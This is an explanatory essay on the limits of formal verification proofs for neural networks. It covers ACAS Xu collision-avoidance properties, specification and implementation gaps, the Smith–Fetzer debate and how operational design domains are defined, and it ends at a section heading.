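# What a Proof About a Neural Network Promises Outside Its Verified Input Domain

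## What a proof about a neural network says and what it assumes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers use neural networks to recognise objects in camera images, read medical scans and choose manoeuvres for aircraft. Nobody writes down the rule that leads from input to output, so engineers can't check it by reading it. Testing helps only partly, because each test covers one input and most networks accept far more inputs than anyone could try.

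Formal verification of neural networks seeks mathematical proofs in place of tests. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a desired property of the output. It tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it fails. Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020.

Neural networks in aircraft, cars and medical devices receive inputs outside the verified set. Sensors sometimes give wrong readings, and the onboard computer may compute a slightly different function from the one the verifier examined. Researchers disagree about what the proof is worth in these cases, and regulators have to decide.

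### The form of the result

Almost every result in the field has the form "for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) satisfies a property P". Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write this as an implication: if x meets the condition that defines X, then f(x) meets the condition that defines P. An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so for an x outside X the theorem is compatible with any output.

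The set X is the verified domain. It is most often an input box, which sets a lower and an upper bound for each input separately, but it can have other shapes, such as the convex hull of a data set. A verifier usually tries to prove the property by looking for a counterexample. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes this as a search for an x in X whose output violates P. The property is proved if the verifier shows that no such x exists.

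Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. Here X is a ball around one example x₀, containing every input within a distance ε of it, and P requires the network to give all of them the same class as x₀. If distance means the largest change in any single input value, the ball is a box. The balls are very small. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe image benchmarks in which each colour value of each pixel may shift by 1/255 of its range, and one in which an indoor robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

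Such proofs also apply only to particular examples. One network in the 2026 competition classifies 83.5% of a standard set of test photographs correctly, and the winning verifier could prove robustness at a radius of 2/255 for 66.0% of them. For a network of the same design at a radius of 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. These percentages do not cover new photographs. An engineer could run the verifier on one, but a proof would show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

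The alternative is to state a property over a box of physical input quantities, such as every combination of distance and speed within given ranges. This box isn't centred on a single example, and an engineer can read it as a description of situations.

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Ladner and colleagues still counted eight of the thirteen tools in the main track that gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. These errors are a reason to check proofs independently. The value of a correct proof is a separate question, which a very small network can illustrate.

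### A worked example

Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the property is that f(x) is never negative, and X is the interval from 0 to 1.

Interval bound propagation, the proof method that needs the least computation, calculates lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. The first hidden unit receives x, which lies between 0 and 1, so its output also lies between 0 and 1. The second receives x − 1, which lies between −1 and 0, so its output is 0. The output layer multiplies these outputs by 1 and −2 and adds the results. The lower limit of the sum uses the lower limit of each unit with a positive weight and the upper limit of each unit with a negative weight, which gives 1·0 − 2·0 = 0. The upper limit is 1·1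 − 2·0 = 1. This proves that f(x) lies between 0 and 1 for every x in X.

At x = 3, the hidden units return 3 and 2, so f(3) = 3 − 4 = −1. The proof is still correct. When x is above 1, the second unit is active and f(x) = 2 − x, which is negative for x above 2.

On the interval from 0 to 1, this network agrees exactly with a simpler one, g(x) = ReLU(x), which is never negative. The two networks therefore cannot be distinguished by their outputs on X, even though only g keeps the property outside X.

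On the interval from 0 to 2, the property is true, but interval bounds fail to prove it because they give a lower limit of 1·0 − 2·1 = −2. This limit combines the first unit's value at x = 0 with the second unit's value at x = 2, and no single input produces both. A verifier of this kind is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false property, but incomplete, so here it returns "unknown". A complete verifier splits the problem at x = 1. For x up to 1, the earlier proof applies. For x from 1 to 2, the second unit is always on, so f(x) equals 2 − x and its lowest value is 0. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) develops a related method that cuts the input box into smaller boxes until the bounds are tight enough.

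The edge of a verified domain may therefore be where the property fails, where the method reached its limit or the computing time ran out, or where an engineer chose to stop checking. The proof doesn't cover an input just past the edge, but the network's output for it may still be good.

### ACAS Xu

The field's oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) how to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. Its designers first computed a table of scores for each possible piece of advice in each situation on a grid. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the grid had 120 million points and the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics computers. They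 trained neural networks to approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space.

The system has seven inputs. Five describe the encounter seen from above: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the ownship, and the two speeds. The sixth is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the seventh is the previous advisory. There are five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. To save computing time, Julian and colleagues limited the sixth input to nine values and trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations of time and previous advisory. Each network takes the other five inputs.

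*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier and tested it on these networks, an early prototype, by checking ten properties, φ1 to φ10. Property φ3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, and requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict". In this version of the networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory, so P is the condition that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The table shows the box for φ3 beside the training ranges given in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022).

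| Input | Training range | Input box of φ3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
| Bearing of intruder | −π to π rad | −0.06 to 0.06 rad |
| Relative heading of intruder | −π to π rad | 3.10 rad or more |
| Speed of ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 980 ft/s or more |
| Speed of intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 960 ft/s or more |

Katz and colleagues proved φ3 for all 42 networks they applied it to, in just under eight hours of computing. Verifiers have become much faster since. ACAS Xu was still a benchmark in the 2026 competition, which allowed 116 seconds for each of the benchmark's 186 problems.

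The box is narrower than the English sentence suggests. If its open-ended bounds are capped at the limits of the training ranges, the box fills about one forty-millionth of the volume of those ranges. The heading bound also covers only one side of head-on. A relative heading of π radians is exactly head-on, and headings of 3.12 and −3.12 radians are each about one degree away from it, on opposite sides. Only the first is in the box, though a pilot would describe both as "directly ahead and moving towards us".

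Larger boxes are harder to verify. The 2017 verifier ran out of time on property φ7, which covers the full training range of one network and forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. The same verifier also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs of one network. It proved robustness around three of them out to 0.1, the largest radius tried. Around the other two, it found counterexamples at 0.05 and proved that none exist at 0.025.

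### Verified domain, training data and operational design domain

The training data and the verified domain are different sets, even in this small example. The training data are a finite collection of examples, here the points of the grid. The verified domain is the set of inputs a proof covers, and it normally contains infinitely many inputs that lie between training examples. It can also extend beyond the training range. Property φ6 requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and its box runs to 62,000 feet, while the training range stops at 60,760. The proof is equally valid over those last 1,240 feet.

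The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of operating conditions for which a developer declares a system or component is designed, such as kinds of airspace, weather, traffic and equipment. Bak and Tran took the operating conditions for their analysis from the training ranges, which is sensible for a prototype but leaves out a good deal. They also had to assume that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the sensors are free of noise and that the ownship follows every advisory immediately, none of which can be expressed as bounds on the five inputs.

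An encounter can therefore be well within the ODD but outside the box for φ3, as nearly all encounters are. It can also be outside the ODD but inside the box. If the ODD assumes that an intruder flies straight, one that swerves takes the aircraft out of its ODD even if all five numbers stay inside the box. The term "domain exit", meaning the moment when operation leaves a domain, is therefore ambiguous unless the domain is specified.

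The inputs that occur in operation form another set, often called the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of this set, so engineers approximate it with small regions around the training examples. They also argue that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour from the network outside the manifold. That is reasonable advice for writing specifications, but it is little help to an aircraft operator, because the aircraft still has to do something when an unforeseen input arrives.

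### From the encounter to the outcome

A proof about f covers one step in a longer process. In ACAS Xu, surveillance sensors first measure the intruder aircraft's position and motion imperfectly. An unscented Kalman filter turns these measurements into a few weighted possible states of the encounter, and each state becomes an input vector. The on-board computer runs the appropriate network's code to compute five scores for each vector. The system then averages the scores by weight, adjusts them with penalties that the designers use for tuning, and issues the advisory with the best result. The ownship turns, the intruder moves, and the cycle repeats every second until the encounter ends in a safe pass or a near collision.

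A premise is anything that must be true for the proof to apply to the system in operation. The chain yields four:

1. The input vector lies in X.
2. The input vector truly represents the world.
3. The program that runs on board computes f.
4. Property P is what safety needs.

The easiest assumption to check is that the input lies in X. If X is a box, this takes two comparisons per input variable, which the computer can make in flight.

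Such a comparison cannot establish that the vector represents the world. If a faulty sensor reports an intruder at 1,700 feet when the true distance is 4,000, all five numbers may still fall inside the box for φ3. The theorem then applies to an encounter that differs from the real one. Cordeiro and colleagues call the general problem the embedding gap. A specification of the whole system describes objects in the world, the verifier handles vectors of numbers, and something has to connect the two. The gap is wider with camera images because a box of pixel values does not correspond to any recognisable set of street scenes.

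The program on board can differ from f in several ways. Verifiers examine an exported copy of the network in a standard file format, and they often reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network runs in rounded floating-point arithmetic. Sometimes researchers alter the network to make verification possible. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that the older standard language for properties allowed only one network per problem, so users with several networks merged them first and ended up verifying a different file from the ones they deployed. In one competition benchmark, about database software, the original design is a tree of small networks, which verifiers handle badly, so the proposers trained one large network to replace it.

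Engineers have to judge whether P is what safety needs, and φ3 shows how much that judgement can matter. The property rules out "clear of conflict" but accepts a turn in either direction. Its speed bounds imply that the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by about 20 feet. Bak and Tran count any pass within 500 feet at the same altitude as a near mid-air collision, so if the aircraft are already at the same altitude, the turn that the property guarantees comes too late to prevent one.

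A subtler problem is that averaging can make the system announce "clear of conflict" even when φ3 holds in every state being averaged. Suppose the filter supplies two equally likely states. In the first, "clear of conflict" scores 1, a left turn 0 and a right turn 10. In the second, the two turns swap scores. Lower scores are better, so "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory in either state, and φ3 holds in both. But the averages are 1 for "clear of conflict" and 5 for each turn, so the system announces "clear of conflict" if the remaining advisories score no better. This could plausibly happen in a head-on encounter, where a small error in bearing can decide which way to turn.

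Property φ3 is an open-loop property, meaning that it relates the network's input to its output in a single run. Collision avoidance is a closed-loop property because it depends on how the network, aircraft and surroundings affect each other over time. Bak and Tran found near collisions in the closed loop even under their favourable assumptions, which is consistent with every open-loop proof that Katz and colleagues had obtained.

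Disagreements about what a proof is worth outside its verified domain are about these four premises. Some researchers hold that the proof guarantees nothing once any of them fails. Others try to choose X so that the system's inputs stay inside it during operation. Still others try to check the premises while the system runs and switch to something simpler when one fails, or to extend the guarantee with safety margins and probabilities.

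## The view that a proof promises nothing beyond its premises

A theorem about a network is an implication, so it gives no information about cases where its "if" part is false. On the strictest view, an engineer who learns that a premise has failed should act as if nothing had been proved and look for other evidence. People who hold this view don't count this limit against verification, because a large part of a proof's value is that its premises have to be written down, which lets other people check them. The argument is decades older than neural network verification and started with ordinary programs on ordinary computers.

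### Smith, Fetzer and the physical machine

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. The people who assessed the threat didn't believe the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that a proof that the warning program was correct would have prevented the alarm.

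Smith argued that designers begin with a model of part of the world, which leaves out most of what is there. They then write a specification of what the system should do and a program that does it, both in terms of the model. A "proof of correctness" shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. Because the proof only compares the program with the specification, it can succeed even when the model they share is wrong. The model behind the 1960 system, for example, made no allowance for the moon. Smith wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call such results proofs of "relative consistency".

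Smith also showed how easily a specification misses what people want. Suppose a program must split a number C into two factors, and the specification asks for any A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, the program can return 1 and 14. If the designer forbids 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Property φ3 of the ACAS Xu networks has a similar weakness, since a network can satisfy it with a turn that comes too late. He still thought such proofs useful. Many simple bugs come from a vague model, and people often find them because attempting a proof requires making the model explicit.

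In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verifying real programs is impossible in principle. He reasoned that a running program is part of a physical machine, and people learn how physical machines behave from experience, which never gives certainty. Mathematical proof does give certainty, but only about abstract objects such as algorithms. On this view, no proof can guarantee what a program will do when a computer executes it. The logician Barwise sets out the argument and the replies to it in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989).

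Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) responded with *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal. They accused Fetzer of attacking a "straw man", arguing that the field did not aim at an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had published exactly that claim. He added that he did not think verification useless and objected only to pursuing it in the belief that it can guarantee a program's performance. In an online post, he listed three places where he had accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

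Other critics addressed the argument itself. Bevier, M. K. Smith and Young granted that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but thought the difference too small to matter. If it did matter, they wrote, no mathematical model of anything physical would be useful. Dobson and Randell treated a proof as evidence that certain kinds of error are impossible in a program. Barwise thought both camps had failed to distinguish clearly between a model and the thing it represents. He considered programmers' models of computers better than most models in applied mathematics, but he was much less confident about models of the environment, because users are hard to predict and unexpected situations are always possible. In collision avoidance, most of the doubt therefore concerns the intruder's flight and the sensor readings.

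The camps disagreed less than the tone of the letters suggests. Nancy Leveson signed the letter against Fetzer, but she wrote in a later column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is almost word for word Smith's position. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's reasoning works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions are all covered by proofs, still test code whose behaviour the proof assumes, configurations the proof leaves out, timing, and whether the kernel's interface is the one they intended.

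### The world, the specification and the requirement

Requirements engineering is the discipline of working out what a system should achieve, and it has a compact way to write Smith's point. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, meaning the computer and its program, from the environment around it. A requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. A specification S is a condition on the events and states that the machine and the environment share, such as sensor signals and motor switches. A third description, W, gives the properties that the environment has whatever the machine does. Jackson's paper uses the letter E for it, and he used W in later work with Pamela Zave, Carl Gunter and Elsa Gunter. Zave traces the framework to a paper that she and Jackson published in 1992. The developer has to show that

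W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from W and S by logic alone, with no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's example is a lift that must stop at a floor. According to W, a sensor at the floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. According to S, the machine switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on. The car therefore stops 0.25 inches below the floor, which is close enough.

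If the brake wears until the car travels 14 inches, the machine still satisfies S and the entailment is still valid, but the car stops 5.75 inches above the floor and a passenger may trip. The mistake is in W, and an engineer would find it by comparing W with the lift rather than by checking the proof.

The most natural objection to the strict view comes from the same example. If the brake had worn only slightly and the car travelled 8.1 inches, it would stop a tenth of an inch higher and nobody would notice. Barwise makes the general point that when axioms are close to the facts and the world is continuous enough, conclusions will be close to the facts too. Engineers rely on this all the time. But "continuous enough" is a premise too, and it can fail. The scores that an ACAS Xu network computes change continuously with its inputs, but the advisory depends on which score is lowest, so a tiny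 change in the inputs can switch it from a left turn to a right turn. Relying on closeness therefore requires another theorem, with its own premises, about how fast the output can change.

Jackson gives two reasons why W is hard to get right. Most of the environment is informal, so almost any general statement about it has exceptions that nobody has listed. A new system also changes its surroundings, and W must describe them as they will be once the system is running. Changes in traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. For example, pilots who come to trust a collision-avoidance system might fly differently from the pilots its designers studied.

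Cordeiro and colleagues divide a full proof into three steps. The first shows that the network has a stated property over vectors of numbers. The second shows that any network with that property solves the intended problem once other code translates objects into vectors and back. The third shows that any program using such a solution meets the requirement on the whole system. Neural network verifiers prove only the first step. The other two depend on how vectors relate to things in the world, and they have much less tool support.

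### Contracts and vacuous truth

Engineers who assemble a system from different suppliers' parts often specify each part with an assume-guarantee contract. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the component's surroundings and G is a guarantee about its behaviour. A component meets the contract if G holds whenever A holds. When A is false, the contract places no requirement on the component or its supplier.

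Suppose a tracking unit guarantees its measurement of the distance to an intruder to within 50 feet, assuming the intruder carries a working transponder. A neural network's guarantee assumes that this measurement is correct to within 50 feet. If an intruder has no transponder, the tracker may report any distance, and the network may then give any advice. The aircraft could collide without either supplier having broken a contract. The contracts are still useful, because a designer who compares them before anyone flies can see that neither guarantee covers aircraft without transponders.

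An assumption can also be impossible to satisfy, which makes the claim vacuously true. Suppose an engineer copies property φ3 but writes the bound on relative heading in degrees, as "178 or more", while the network takes radians and another line limits the heading to between −π and π. No number is both at least 178 and at most π, so the verified domain is empty. A verifier that searches this domain for a counterexample will find none, and unless it checks for an empty domain, it will report the property as proved. It would also report as proved that the network always advises "clear of conflict" on the same domain.

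A specification can also be empty because it requires nothing of the program. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, uses this to refute the claim that verification is impossible. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a single inference proves that any program meets it. The refutation is sound, but such a proof gives no reason to rely on the program.

Engineers can catch an impossible assumption by asking the solver for one example that satisfies it, or by trying to prove something absurd from it. These checks don't catch an assumption that is possible but false. The assumption in the worn lift brake example would pass both, because a lift can coast 8 inches.

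### Where the bugs were in verified systems

If this view is right, failures of verified software should cluster around the assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, feeding the systems faulty network traffic and disk errors, and testing the verification tools.

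| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols with proofs | 0 | none |
| Shim layer | 11 | A server applies a duplicated message twice and overwrites newer data |
| Specification | 2 | A check on a client program repeats its own "if" condition, so it always passes |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the prover crashes, a build tool accepts any program as verified |

The shim layer is the code, usually written without proofs, that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs in three verified prototypes for more than eight months and found none. In one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users, but the absence of protocol bugs in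 all three prototypes is still impressive.

One of the bugs classed under the shim layer is harder to categorize. A Verdi server crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory. The proof covered the values the function returns but not the memory it needs. Programmers would call this a bug in the function, and logicians a false assumption about the machine.

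The Chapar developers took the strict view when they responded to three of the bugs. They stated that the promised consistency holds if the communication properties in their model hold. Those properties did not hold because Chapar's servers used a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. The developers suggested ways to repair the premise, such as using a different network protocol or adding acknowledgements for messages. Because the proof had already excluded errors in the verified protocol itself, people knew to look at the assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues used the same idea to build tests aimed at the assumptions, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

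The more encouraging half of this result only partly carries over to neural networks, because a proof can exclude errors only in what its specification describes. The specification of a distributed protocol describes nearly everything its users want, for instance that several servers behave like a single one. No comparable specification exists for a network that recognises pedestrians, and φ3 covers a tiny fraction of what a collision-avoidance network must do.

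### The program that actually runs

Papers on neural network verification often leave unstated the premise that the deployed program computes the function the verifier examined. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the two the implementation gap, and they observe that most publications take for granted that a guarantee about the function also holds for the program.

Rounding in ordinary addition can make a property true of a mathematical function but false of a program that computes it. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed count of significant binary digits and rounds away the rest. Single precision keeps 24, so it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. If a program adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. If it adds 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first and the 1 last, the result is 1. A property that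 requires this sum to be positive therefore holds for the mathematical function and for the second program, but not for the first. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the same example for double precision, with 2⁵³ as the large number.

Most sums in a network have much smaller rounding errors. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error from adding n numbers in single precision, in any order, to roughly (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 50 numbers between −1 and 1, that is at most about 0.00015. The error becomes serious when large numbers cancel, or when the verifier has proved a property by a very small margin. Large weights can also magnify errors as they pass from layer to layer.

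To know which sum a program computes, an engineer therefore has to know the order of its operations, and the standard file format for networks does not record it. Cordeiro and colleagues list several ways in which the order or the arithmetic changes between machines:

- Processors that work in parallel may finish their parts of a sum in a different order on each run.
- Graphics hardware may switch between different algorithms for the same convolution, the operation at the heart of most image networks.
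- Software may merge neighbouring layers to save time or memory.
- Mathematical libraries round functions such as the exponential in different ways.

In one cited comparison, the same training run on different platforms gave accuracies that differed by 2.9%. In another, the difference across a whole image-recognition pipeline was 6%, although that figure includes the effects of camera noise and image processing as well as arithmetic. Szász and colleagues found that the verifiers they tested do not reliably bound what deployed networks compute.

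Engineers have some ways to narrow the gap, but each has drawbacks. They could verify the low-level code itself, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that software verifiers have difficulty handling programs of this size. Automated testing works better on large programs but can't prove them correct. Networks that use integer arithmetic give results that don't depend on the order of operations, as long as the numbers don't overflow, but they need different verification methods. The gap is probably smallest for a network like those in ACAS Xu, if a single processor evaluates it in a fixed order, and much harder to narrow for a large image network on a graphics card.

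### Proofs relative to a world model

Some researchers accept that every proof is conditional and conclude that W should be stated mathematically. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of advanced AI systems supply a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which sets out the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In Jackson's terms, the world model is W and the safety specification is R. The proof would then be about effects in the world, whereas a typical verifier's proof is only about the network's output.

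Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such world models can't be good enough. He expects guarantees about physical behaviour to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods. Many threats that people most want to exclude involve biology or human behaviour, for which no sufficiently detailed model exists. Even with a perfect model, a prediction needs accurate data on the starting conditions, which nobody can measure well enough.

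Dickson's objection is strong against models that have to predict what will happen. A safety proof can use a weaker model that allows many possible futures, and the proof holds if the real one is among them. A model of an intruder aircraft needn't predict its path if it allows every path the aircraft can physically fly. But a more permissive model leaves fewer properties that can be proved. If the intruder may turn at any moment, some encounters have no safe advisory, so no network can be proved safe. Bak and Tran's assumption that the intruder flies straight makes analysis easier but excludes many real encounters.

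The disagreement therefore depends on whether a model can be broad enough to include what really happens and still narrow enough for a useful proof. This seems achievable over short periods for an aircraft whose performance limits are known, but Dickson's doubts look well founded for an AI system that talks to millions of people. In both cases, engineers have to establish by observation that reality stays within the model, as Smith argued.

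### How people read a certificate

The last charge against verification is that it misleads its audience. Smith called it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to speak of correctness when they have shown only that two formal descriptions are compatible. Even experts can take the word at face value. The designers of Euclid, a 1970s programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to have a proof. They treated a conditional guarantee as unconditional, and so omitted features that would have helped when a condition failed.

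A condition was also dropped during the Fetzer debate. In an article about the limits of proofs, Barwise explained Hoare's claim by quoting his statement that people can deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that the quotation omitted Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that an earlier draft had marked the omission with an ellipsis, which was later lost. He added that the restored words were still ambiguous, since "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

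Defenders of verification reply that a theorem isn't at fault when people read it carelessly. Paulson points to Avra Cohn, a Cambridge colleague who worked on hardware proofs and criticised exaggerated claims about what they covered. She still rejected Fetzer's analysis. Test results also depend on conditions, which people seldom write down. On this view, the remedy is to publish the premises with the result.

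This view is fair, but it requires a certificate to include more than "verified" or "certified robust" usually conveys. A complete certificate for φ3 would identify the network file and the onboard program's arithmetic, give all five input ranges, and state how accurate the sensors must be. It would also have to state that a turn in either direction satisfies the property, even if the aircraft are less than a second apart.

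## The view that the verified domain can be made to match operation

Many aerospace engineers think the verified domain X has been described badly and that better engineering can fix it. If engineers could choose X so that it contained every input the network will receive in service, the premise that the input lies in X would always hold, and nobody would need to ask what the proof is worth outside X.

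A very large verified domain X is easy to define, but the property may be false somewhere in it or too hard to prove. X therefore has to closely fit the inputs that occur in operation, which engineers know only through samples, physical laws and expert judgement.

### From a description to numerical ranges

Operating conditions usually start as text, such as "take-off from any airport the airline serves". *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) explains how aviation engineers turn such text into numbers. They start with the conditions in which the whole aircraft must work, assign part of them to each subsystem, and continue down to the neural network. The part assigned to a component is its operational design domain (ODD). It consists of parameters, each with a range of permitted values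 and sometimes how often those values occur. The parameters describe the surroundings (such as air temperature), the aircraft's state (such as altitude), and the health of the system (such as whether it has to keep working after a sensor fails).

Their example is a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly, with speed given as a Mach number (the ratio of airspeed to the local speed of sound). A component for the take-off phase has an operational design domain (ODD) of Mach 0 to 0.4 and −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The component contains a network and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the network to altitudes of 0 feet or more, and the surrounding code has to handle altitudes below that.

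Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the developers meant to include these aircraft, the written ODD is too small, and the developers may not notice until the system is in service. They can then raise the limit to Mach 0.5, but they have to repeat any proof over the larger set.

Some parameters of the operating environment never become network inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a table that records each parameter's range, distribution and, where possible, the sensor that supplies it. The weather in a camera image has no sensor of its own and reaches the network only through the pixels. Developers can collect images in rain, but they cannot express rain as a bound on an input. The method also assumes that any condition missing from the description of the operating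 environment has no effect on the system, which developers have to check separately.

### Data points in and around the domain

Kaakai and colleagues classify the data a network may receive by how the data relates to the ODD. The examples below are for the take-off network.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
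| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Data inside the ODD only because of an error | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, when a scaling error has turned 20,000 into 2,000 |
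| Novelty | Data inside the ODD that a missing parameter would have excluded | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

How an input is classified depends on the component. For example, Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the network but a feasible corner case for the component that contains it.

Inliers and novelties matter most for the value of a proof. Both lie inside the verified domain and pass a range check even if that domain matches the ODD exactly, so a more accurate boundary does not remove them. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent sensors to catch inliers. They concede that monitoring may not detect novelties at all, since engineers who could detect them would already have added the missing parameter to the ODD.

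### Boxes and convex hulls

A range for each parameter gives an input box, which suits existing tools. The verifier α,β-CROWN, for example, takes a box as its input domain, according to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026). Engineers often take the ranges from the training data. Cong Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, objects that a box built this way treats the inputs as independent. Liu works at the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, where many inputs are sensor measurements that rise and fall together. The box therefore contains combinations that never occur, and a counterexample among them is useless for certification.

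Liu proposes the convex hull of the data instead, which is the smallest convex set that contains every data point. It consists of all weighted averages of those points. Leading verifiers can accept it directly because it is described by linear inequalities, which they already handle.

An invented example in the take-off envelope shows what each choice gains and loses. Let m be the Mach number and h the altitude in thousands of feet. The recorded take-offs span 0 to 0.4 in m and 0 to 15 in h, and their convex hull has four corners: (0, 0), (0, 6), (0.4, 15) and (0.4, 0). The corner (0, 6) is an aircraft standing on the highest runway in the data. Suppose the network computes a thrust setting

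f(m, h) = 9 + 20m − h

and the property is that f is never negative.

Over the box, f is lowest at m = 0 and h = 15, where it equals −6. The verifier reports this point as a counterexample, but the engineers dismiss it because it describes an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet. Because f is linear, its lowest value over the hull is at a corner. Its values at the four corners are 9, 3, 2 and 17, so the property holds there and the verifier proves it.

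Now the airline starts flying to El Alto in Bolivia, where the runway is at about 13,300 feet. An aircraft starting its take-off there has m = 0 and h = 13.3, which gives f = −4.3. This is a real failure at a point inside the box but outside the hull, so the proof over the hull doesn't cover it. The failed proof over the box was a warning of sorts, but the engineers had dismissed the counterexample as impossible and had no reason to look for others nearby. If they add El Alto to the data, the hull grows to include it and the verifier finds the failure, but somebody has to think of adding it first.

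The hull removes impossible combinations only if the data come from real or realistic operation. The training points for ACAS Xu form a full grid, so their convex hull is the box again. A hull can also add impossible or irrelevant inputs, because it fills the space between data points. If every recorded intruder is almost directly behind the aircraft, at bearings near −170 or 170 degrees, the hull includes a bearing of 0, which is straight ahead. These extra inputs make a proof harder to obtain but don't weaken it.

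The verified domain can also take other shapes. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) describes using small boxes around individual data points instead of one global box. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) presents a verifier that uses zonotopes, symmetric shapes whose sides can slant to follow a correlation between inputs. The verifier repeatedly cuts away parts of the domain that cannot contain a counterexample.

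### Measuring how much of the domain the data cover

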